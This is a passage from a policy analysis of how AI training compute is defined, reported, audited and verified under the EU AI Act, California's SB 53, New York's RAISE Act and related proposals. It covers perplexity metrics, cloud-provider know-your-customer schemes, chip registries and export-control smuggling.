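Combining models can also lead to double counting. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10²⁵ FLOP each and averages their parameters. Counting the shared pre-training once gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while adding the two models' full totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁶. Only the lower figure matches the computation performed, but the guidelines don't specify which to use.

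When a different firm modifies the model, the rules must also specify who is responsible. Under the guidelines, a firm normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. If the original model poses systemic risk and the firm can neither find out nor estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

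These two limits can lead to opposite results. Suppose a firm uses 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model whose training took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The firm does not become a provider if it knows the original total, because its limit is then 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it doesn't know the total, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the firm becomes a provider. Developers of closed models rarely publish their totals, so this difference will matter more as firms use more computation to modify models. The Commission thinks few modifications currently meet the one-third test.

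California has no equivalent rule. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. The total includes "the original training run", which suggests that the firm must count it. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and a firm that only fine-tuned the model has not used that much itself.

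According to Lawfare, if a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the original model, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, an open model from China, for customer service. If the total excludes that compute, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could deploy products near the frontier with little oversight by fine-tuning open models. The largest Qwen3 model in the *ÜberWeb* estimates used 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for the Airbnb example to work, but it would work for an open model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawfare proposes counting the cumulative compute while narrowing which companies qualify as frontier developers. This seems better than excluding the original model's compute, because the capability came from the whole training history, even though the company doing the fine-tuning paid for only a small part of it.

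### One model under each definition

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train a model, 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The table gives these amounts in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Definition | Pre-training | Synthetic data | Reinforcement learning | Total | Threshold | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 1 | Systemic risk presumed |
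| SB 53 and RAISE, listed items only | 6 | not counted | 3 | 9 | 10 | Not a frontier model |
| SB 53 and RAISE, with synthetic data | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 10 | Frontier model |
| Forum, end-to-end training only | 6 | probably not counted | 3 | 9 | none | None |

In the EU, the model is above the threshold under any of these definitions, since pre-training alone is six times the threshold. In California and New York, the result depends on whether synthetic data counts, which neither law settles. If all of it counts, the model is above the threshold. If the discarded nine-tenths is excluded, the total is 9.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. An abandoned branch of 2 × 10²⁵ would take the model above the threshold even without synthetic data, if a court regarded the branch as part of the original training run.

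The EU result is just as sensitive to the choice of definition for a smaller model. If every amount were a tenth as large, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ with synthetic data and 9 × 10²⁴ without it. The Commission's definition would then put the model above the threshold, but the narrower definitions would not.

However, the Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A provider that honestly estimated 9 × 10²⁴ would meet this standard if the true total was no more than 1.17 × 10²⁵. The permitted error is therefore larger than the effect of including synthetic data. A detailed list of what to count has limited value near the threshold while the tolerance is this wide.

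### How well the total tracks capability

Even a perfectly specified total is useful only if it helps regulators find the models that concern them. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter, partly because more capable models are likely to have more users who rely on them more heavily, so their failures would do more harm. The filter can rank models incorrectly as long as it includes the dangerous ones without including more harmless ones than the regulator can examine. The Frontier Model Forum also supports compute as one of several triggers for closer evaluation, though it would prefer thresholds based more directly on capabilities once suitable measures exist.

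The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work well. Gupta and colleagues object that a small model trained on sufficiently specific data can match a much larger one at a particular task, so a threshold could miss a small model that specialises in something dangerous. Using the threshold only as a first filter would not solve this problem, because nobody would examine a model that fell below it.

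Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI applied extensive post-training to a smaller model instead of building on the larger GPT-4.5. Post-training requires a lot of testing and high-quality data, which take more time and money to produce for a large model, and competition left OpenAI little time. If this outside estimate is right, GPT-5 had a lower total than GPT-4.5 despite being newer.

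Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the reversal as a pause. Earlier GPT models had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as their predecessors, and pre-training GPT-5 on that trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of the estimated 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve performance. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

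The GPT-5 case weakens the idea that a higher total means a more capable model, but it weakens the case for using a compute threshold as a filter less. If both models exceed the threshold, it doesn't matter which has the higher total. A threshold would miss a model if better methods let its developer reach frontier capabilities with a total below it. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. SB 53 provides no similar power for individual models, and its findings state that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks that require more legislation.

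Computation spent after training is a further problem. A model can often solve harder problems by generating a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation but leaves its training compute unchanged. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much.

Adding inference to the training total would not solve this. Transformer cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power went to inference, and much of that use depends on how many customers a model has. An ordinary model could exceed the threshold because it is widely used, while a powerful model with a few internal users stayed below it. The relevant quantity is how much computation someone can devote to a single task. A regulator could ask developers to evaluate models using large inference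 budgets and report the budget with each result, but it would get the results only after training.

### Effective compute and perplexity

Effective compute is meant to correct the total for better methods. It is the actual training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor, which is how many times as much computation an older reference method would need for the same result. If a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as the reference, the effective compute is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ even though the actual compute does not.

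A developer can measure the efficiency factor by training a series of small models with each method and comparing how much computation each method needs to reach the same error. The developer then has to assume that the advantage holds at a scale thousands of times larger. The factor also depends on the task, since a method may help more with mathematics than with writing. Most of the evidence would come from confidential experiments that a regulator could not easily repeat.

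A simpler response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If efficiency doubled every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years to cover the same capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can work out their status before training and whether outsiders can verify it. Effective compute meets both criteria poorly. A lower threshold in ordinary operations meets them well, but it would also cover more developers who still use inefficient methods.

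OpenAI has proposed measuring the trained model's perplexity instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions.

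OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent and then 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 per cent, but he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

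Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects better methods and data as well as more operations. A developer that halves the computation needed to reach a given score gets no advantage under a perplexity limit. For this reason, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, writing in a personal capacity, calls perplexity much better than compute alone in a comment that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

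But perplexity does not capture much of what happens after pre-training. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capabilities without lowering a model's perplexity. On OpenAI's own chart, as thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart, and most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit would have captured very little of that progress.

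Scores are also difficult to compare between companies. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a model with shorter tokens makes more predictions, which are usually easier. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one uses tokens averaging four bytes and the other three. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.8 per token, the second has 0.6. Averaging over bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, and Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte for that reason.

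Companies would still need a common test. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Most companies do not have access to that data. If OpenAI shared it more widely, other developers might train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores would improve without their models becoming correspondingly more capable. A regulator could keep its own secret test set, but it would need access to each model to run the test. It would also have to choose the text carefully, because a score on one company's code may be a poor guide to how well a model predicts biology papers.

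## Reporting compute to an authority

A training compute total matters legally only once someone has to disclose it. The EU has the most detailed reporting procedure. In the United States, compute mainly determines which developers the state laws cover, and the federal order that required reports is no longer in force.

### The EU procedure

The European Commission tells the provider, the firm that will put the model on the market, to estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists.

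The two weeks run from the day the provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, which can be long before the model crosses it. Suppose a provider plans a 53-day run on 5,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The chips perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so the forecast total is 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the provider does not have to notify. On day 30 it decides to extend the run by ten days, which raises the forecast to about 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The notification is due by day 44, although the run does not cross the threshold until day 59. Only the provider knows when it made the decision, so a regulator needs dated copies of each forecast to check that the notification was on time.

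The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers send it to a dedicated mailbox at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which reproduces a Commission page. The permitted error is 30 per cent, so an honest report of 2.3 × 10²⁵ would be acceptable if the true total was between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵, and the second significant figure therefore means little. The guidelines do not require the notification to include chip-hours, chip types or number formats, although a regulator would need these to calculate the implied utilisation.

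The AI Office can obtain more detail from the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must record a model's architecture, training process, computational resources and energy consumption, keep the record up to date, and provide it on request. This duty also covers general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP, but open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption is partly circular, because a provider that estimates its open-source model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may not have to keep the documentation that would show whether the estimate is right. Under the guidelines, every provider should document the assumptions behind its estimate, but the guidelines are not binding.

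Few people see the information that developers report. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and national authorities have to ask the AI Office to request documents for them. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documentation, and the FAQ does not list training compute as part of that documentation. The public gets a summary of the training data.

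A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. The provider's extra duties continue while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the provider's case, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

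### What the Commission can do with a report

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, require corrective measures, recall a model from the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties on model providers and the power to fine them already apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

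If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider, but only if it finds out about the model. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so staying silent does not legally exempt the provider.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data. Neither description mentions training compute.

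The Office has few people to check compute figures. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and they also have to deal with the risks that the models pose. Insiders may be a better source on false reports. The Office has opened an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, which *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes as a secure inbox where they can also answer follow-up questions. An engineer who knows that a run used twice the declared number of chips could expose an error that nobody would find in the notification. But this works only if someone knows the true figure and chooses to report it.

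The EU rules also depend on the provider's plans for the model. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act's scope. If so, a developer could train a model far above 10²⁵ FLOP purely for research and have no duty to report it. That may be acceptable in a law about products on the European market, but an agreement to limit training would need a reporting duty that begins with the training run.

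### State laws and the revoked federal order

California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide who counts as a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. None of these duties requires a developer to file its compute total. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

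A developer therefore decides privately whether SB 53 covers it. The hypothetical developer whose total was 9 × 10²⁵ operations without synthetic data and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with it could read the law narrowly and file nothing. California would then have no figure to question and no record of how the developer interpreted the law. An EU provider just below 10²⁵ FLOP also files no notification, but the AI Office can usually ask for its documentation.

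President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover their training activities, security measures and safety test results. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster qualified if its peak speed exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and its internal network speed exceeded 100 gigabits per second.

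The cluster duty applied to far fewer companies than the model threshold might suggest. Reaching the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The hypothetical firm that trained a model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 25,000 chips had a quarter of that speed. It would have had to report the model but not the cluster, so the government could not have used a cluster report to check the firm's claims about its training.

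President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a study of which hardware-based methods are feasible, attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179. That order came three days later and told agencies to review what they had done under the revoked order. Ansari also concludes that Executive Order 14110 showed compute reporting to be administratively workable. The evidence for this is thin, because the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when the order ended.

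| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the compute threshold decides | Must anyone file a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Which models the law presumes to pose systemic risk (10²⁵ FLOP) | Yes, the provider's estimate |
| California SB 53 | In force | Who is a frontier developer (10²⁶ operations) | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Who is a frontier developer (10²⁶ operations) | No |
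| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Who had to report on models (10²⁶ operations) or clusters (10²⁰ per second) | Yes, for the power of large clusters |

### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips, so the provider knows something about their training. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government apply know-your-customer rules like those for banks to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. The banking rules require banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones.

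Under the proposed scheme, the provider first identifies the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners, who are the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. The customer states what it wants the chips for and whether it will rent them to others. As the customer uses the chips, the provider converts chip-hours into operations and compares the total with a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without having passed the checks loses access. The provider reports customers that match a high-risk profile to the government and keeps records of whom it served or refused.

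Cloud providers already have most of the information needed for reporting, because they bill by the hour and know which chips they have supplied and how the chips are connected. But they generally do not see the customer's code, data or model, and some sell "confidential computing" services designed to make it impossible for them to do so. A customer's stated purpose is therefore hard to check.

Chip-hours alone leave training compute very uncertain. Suppose a customer rents 20 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit numbers, the chips perform 20 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At peak speed in 8-bit numbers, they could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use could be two to four times what the final training run takes, because development involves repeated attempts. If so, the first estimate implies a final run of between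 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer might also have used the chips to run a chatbot and done no training with them.

The provider can still tell when a customer is large enough to warrant checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers either use far less compute than a frontier run or exceed the threshold from the start. An order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team, so the provider can make the checks before training begins.

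According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Some divided their transactions ("structuring") to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. A compute threshold gives AI developers a similar incentive to stay below it.

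### One run across three providers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, split equally among three cloud providers. Each provider supplies about 28 million H100-hours. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, each estimates that its customer has used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 per cent of a 10²⁶ threshold. This is below the 50 per cent warning level, so no provider acts, although the whole run is 20 per cent over the threshold.

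If the providers assumed peak speed instead, each would calculate about 10²⁶ FLOP and notice the customer. But they would also get a 50 per cent warning about any customer that had used only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. They would have to investigate more customers, and they would still not know that the three parts belonged to the same run.

A developer can end up in this position without trying to hide anything. It might pre-train a model at one provider, generate synthetic data at another and run reinforcement learning at a third. Using the amounts from the earlier comparison of definitions, these stages take 60, 20 and 30 per cent of the threshold. One provider gets the first warning and none gets the second, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold. Splitting training by stage is also easier than splitting a single run, because developers prefer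 to do a single run on one large cluster with fast connections.

Providers would have to combine their records to find such cases. But their customer lists are commercially valuable, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. They suggest that the government publish guidance, noting that US authorities have allowed competitors to share information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

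After finding their common customers, the providers still need a total. One standard method is secret sharing, in which each provider splits its figure into random numbers that add up to it and gives one number to each participant. In the example of the three providers with 40 units each, where a unit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the first splits its 40 into 70, −55 and 25, the second into −10, 20 and 30, and the third into 15, 60 and −35. The first participant adds the first number from each provider and gets 75. The second gets 25 and the third gets 20. These subtotals add up to the correct total of 120, and no single participant has seen another provider's figure.

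Even the total reveals something, since each provider can subtract its own 40 and learn that its competitors sold the customer 80 between them. A better system would reveal only whether the total exceeds the threshold, and tell only the regulator. Cryptographers have methods for such comparisons, but the pooling scheme would also have to solve several problems that cryptography does not:

- Providers need the same identifier for the same customer. Two subsidiaries with different names will not match unless the providers trace them to a common owner.
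- They need the same rule for converting chip-hours into operations, including the assumed utilisation and number format.
- If one provider rents chips from another and sublets them, both may report the same hours.
- The scheme needs a rule for when to start and stop adding. A customer's total over five years may cover many models, while a total for each quarter could divide a single run.

The result would also be only as accurate as the figures that providers enter. If a provider understated a customer's hours, the total would still appear valid, and providers in countries outside the scheme would contribute no figures. Pooling would not reveal chips that a developer owns. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of extending the duties to large companies' own data centres, but these companies would then be reporting on themselves.

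### Does any regime check the figures independently?

Ansari argues that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on self-reported compute figures, and that none can independently check, by technical means, that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. This description fits the UK poorly, because its AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement and has no compute threshold. The claim was right about the EU when the study appeared in April 2026, and it still seems right after the August changes.

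The Commission's new legal powers let it demand documents, punish false answers and test a model's capabilities. It would not learn from any of this how many tokens the developer used in training, how much synthetic data was discarded, or whether there was another model it did not know about. California and New York do not collect the compute figure, so they have even less to check.

Even without a technical check, a regulator can compare the hours a developer declares with its bills from cloud providers. A provider has its own legal liabilities, and a developer that wanted to falsify its hours would need the provider's help or silence. Ansari rates the use of such billing records as feasible today. However, each provider has only its own records, and a developer with its own data centres may receive no bill for computing at all. An ordinary audit could therefore find many false declarations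 by a developer that rents all its chips from a few known companies, but it would be much less reliable for the largest developers if they train on their own chips.

### Records for an audit

An auditor needs enough information to recalculate the total both ways and to find out what the remaining chip-hours were used for. At least some of the records should come from someone other than the developer.

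| Record | Source | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts, with their assumptions | Developer | Whether the developer notified on time |
| Active parameters, context lengths and tokens for each training stage | Developer | The total from the model method |
| A log of every job, including abandoned ones, with its purpose, chips, hours and number format | Developer | The total from the hardware method and the implied utilisation |
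| Tokens generated as synthetic data, including those discarded | Developer | Whether the total includes everything the rule requires |
| Invoices and contracts, including any subletting | Cloud providers | Whether the job log accounts for all rented chip-hours |
| Chip purchases and electricity bills | Suppliers and utilities | Whether the job log is plausible for chips the developer owns |

Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, and its invoices show 12 million H100-hours. The job log lists 7.5 million hours for the model, 3 million for experiments and 1 million for inference, leaving half a million unexplained. At peak 16-bit speed, 7.5 million hours would give 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the reported figure implies a plausible utilisation of 30 per cent. At the same utilisation, the unexplained hours would add about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, too little to take the model over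 the threshold.

The hours labelled as experiments matter more. They come to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and if they were part of the model's training, the total would be 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer should have notified the authority. The auditor should therefore spend most of the time on these jobs, comparing their stated purposes with the saved models and datasets they produced. Under a rule that required an explanation only for unlabelled hours, the auditor would have focused on the half million unlabelled hours, which could not change the result.

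Developers could also edit their logs before an audit. To detect this, a regulator could have them deposit a cryptographic hash of the log every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file would produce a different code. The auditor could then tell whether the developer had changed the log, but not whether the original entries were true. The developer should keep these records for as long as it uses the model or builds on it, because the compute used to train the model counts toward the total for any model built on it.

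These records would allow a good audit of the chips the auditor knows about. The invoices in the example account for 12 million hours because the auditor asked the right cloud providers. If the developer had another supplier or an undisclosed data centre, the reported total could be far too low even if all the records matched.

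## Finding the chips and the data centres

To rule out training at undeclared sites, a verifier needs to know roughly how many AI chips exist and where they are, and be able to notice when enough of them for a large training run go missing.

### How much there is to find

A rule's compute threshold determines how many missing chips matter. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,500 chips for 90 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts (MW).

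Newer chips do the same work with less power. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip one generation newer than the H100, has a 16-bit peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table assumes 2 kilowatts per B200 and 40 per cent utilisation for both chips.

| Chip | Run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Chips for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 45 MW | 8,000 | 11 MW |
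| H100 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 4.5 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| B200 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 14,300 | 29 MW | 3,500 | 7 MW |
| B200 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,430 | 2.9 MW | 350 | 0.7 MW |

The size of the site depends heavily on how long the run can take. A company racing its competitors would not want to wait a year for a run to finish, but a state hiding one might. Training in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve every chip count in the table. A verifier enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP against a patient state might therefore have to find a few hundred chips, while one enforcing 10²⁶ against a hurried company could look for tens of thousands.

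### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and distributed training could let many sites act as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow enough to monitor. The verifier would locate the chips at a starting point, such as the factory, and then keep them under observation.

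Suppose a factory ships a million chips in a year. Registered sites report 960,000 of them, distributors hold 25,000, and owners have reported 5,000 as scrapped. The remaining 10,000, or 1 per cent, are unaccounted for. If they were H100s, they could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, three times the EU threshold. If the sites' count is uncertain by 1 per cent, the gap could be anywhere from about 400 to 19,600 chips. An inventory can therefore be accurate to within 1 per cent and still miss enough chips for a large run, and the same percentage error will amount to more chips as the world's stock grows.

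A registry would keep this account up to date. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a non-profit body to coordinate compute governance, would give each AI chip a unique identifier when it is made and send the details to that body. The registry would cover chips that could feasibly do a significant part of the training of a high-risk model. One argument for including borderline chips is that the body can easily remove them later, whereas it may never trace chips it left out at the start. The registry would stay accurate only if owners reported every chip they sold, moved or scrapped.

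Many data centres rent space to customers who bring their own servers, so some operators may not know which chips they house. According to a legal advisory on Mondaq, US export controls apply to the chips themselves, so even a non-US operator may be liable for restricted chips that a tenant has installed. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The risk of liability gives operators a reason to record whose chips they hold, and a registry could use those records.

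A government can also search for chips on its own territory. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty, suggests that states require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, examine distributors' sales and financial records, and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. It expects states to locate large data centres in days or weeks. These powers would work well against a private owner but would do much less to reassure other countries that the government itself was not hiding chips, a problem the draft acknowledges. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) depends on solving this problem, because its proposed limits on training would bind the United States and China and would be verified by tracking chips.

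Inventories that include several kinds of chip also need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. This makes stocks easy to add up, but it uses theoretical speeds, so two stocks with the same total may differ in how well they can train a large model.

### Inspections, images and electricity

International inspectors could start counting chips with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. The inspectors would need the state's consent, and they could only visit sites they know about.

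Satellite images can help identify places to visit. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, Epoch AI compiles its inventory of large data centres by finding candidates in company announcements, permits and requests for grid connections, then using satellite images to confirm that construction is under way. It estimates capacity from the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment, the substation and any chip counts the company has disclosed.

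The estimates can be far off even when researchers have found the right building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's acknowledgement that actual cooling capacity may be as much as twice or as little as half its model's estimate, depending on fan speed. If the model gives 60 MW for a site, the true figure could be from 30 to 120 MW, enough for 21,000 to 86,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes more chips than the lower figure but less than half the upper figure.

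Epoch AI also expects to miss some obscure sites, and notes that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Every site in the table above is below 100 MW. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's inventory belong to companies that announce their projects and apply for permits normally, so finding them is weak evidence that Epoch AI would find a site whose owner wanted to hide it.

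Electricity use is harder to conceal than a company's plans. Utilities already meter large customers, and infrared images can show the heat from a data centre. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but warns that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. His example of sustained power use in a large training run is the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which is a three-hundredth of the 45 MW in the earlier example and too little to stand out on a city's grid.

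Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. The rate matters because hidden sites would be rare. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites that use enough electricity to be worth checking, one of which is a hidden AI data centre. A method that flags 95 per cent of AI sites and 2 per cent of the others would probably find it, but would also wrongly flag about 40 sites. Forty inspections may be acceptable in a verifier's own country, but a rival state is unlikely to allow so many on such weak grounds.

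People who know about a hidden site may be the best source of evidence about it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, but think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide meaningful evidence on their own. These methods need little new technology, so states could use them soon. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. An intelligence agency may also be unable to show other countries its evidence.

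The chance that someone reports a site depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. In practice, these chances are not independent, because a state would choose people it trusted and could threaten all of them at once. The 87 per cent estimate is therefore probably too high for a secret government project, though it may be reasonable for a company whose employees can resign and talk to a regulator.

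### Chips that have already gone missing

US controls on exporting advanced chips to China offer some evidence of how well governments currently track chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher interviewed for the article, says smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them on. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000.

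At $40,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy 25,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. This is only a rough conversion, since smuggled chips may cost more and include models other than the H100, and a single developer may not have had them all.

Later cases suggest that smuggling on this scale continued. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the same price, even $2 billion would buy 50,000 H100s, more than a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. These are allegations, and such cases are a poor basis for estimating total smuggling because they include only the schemes that investigators found.

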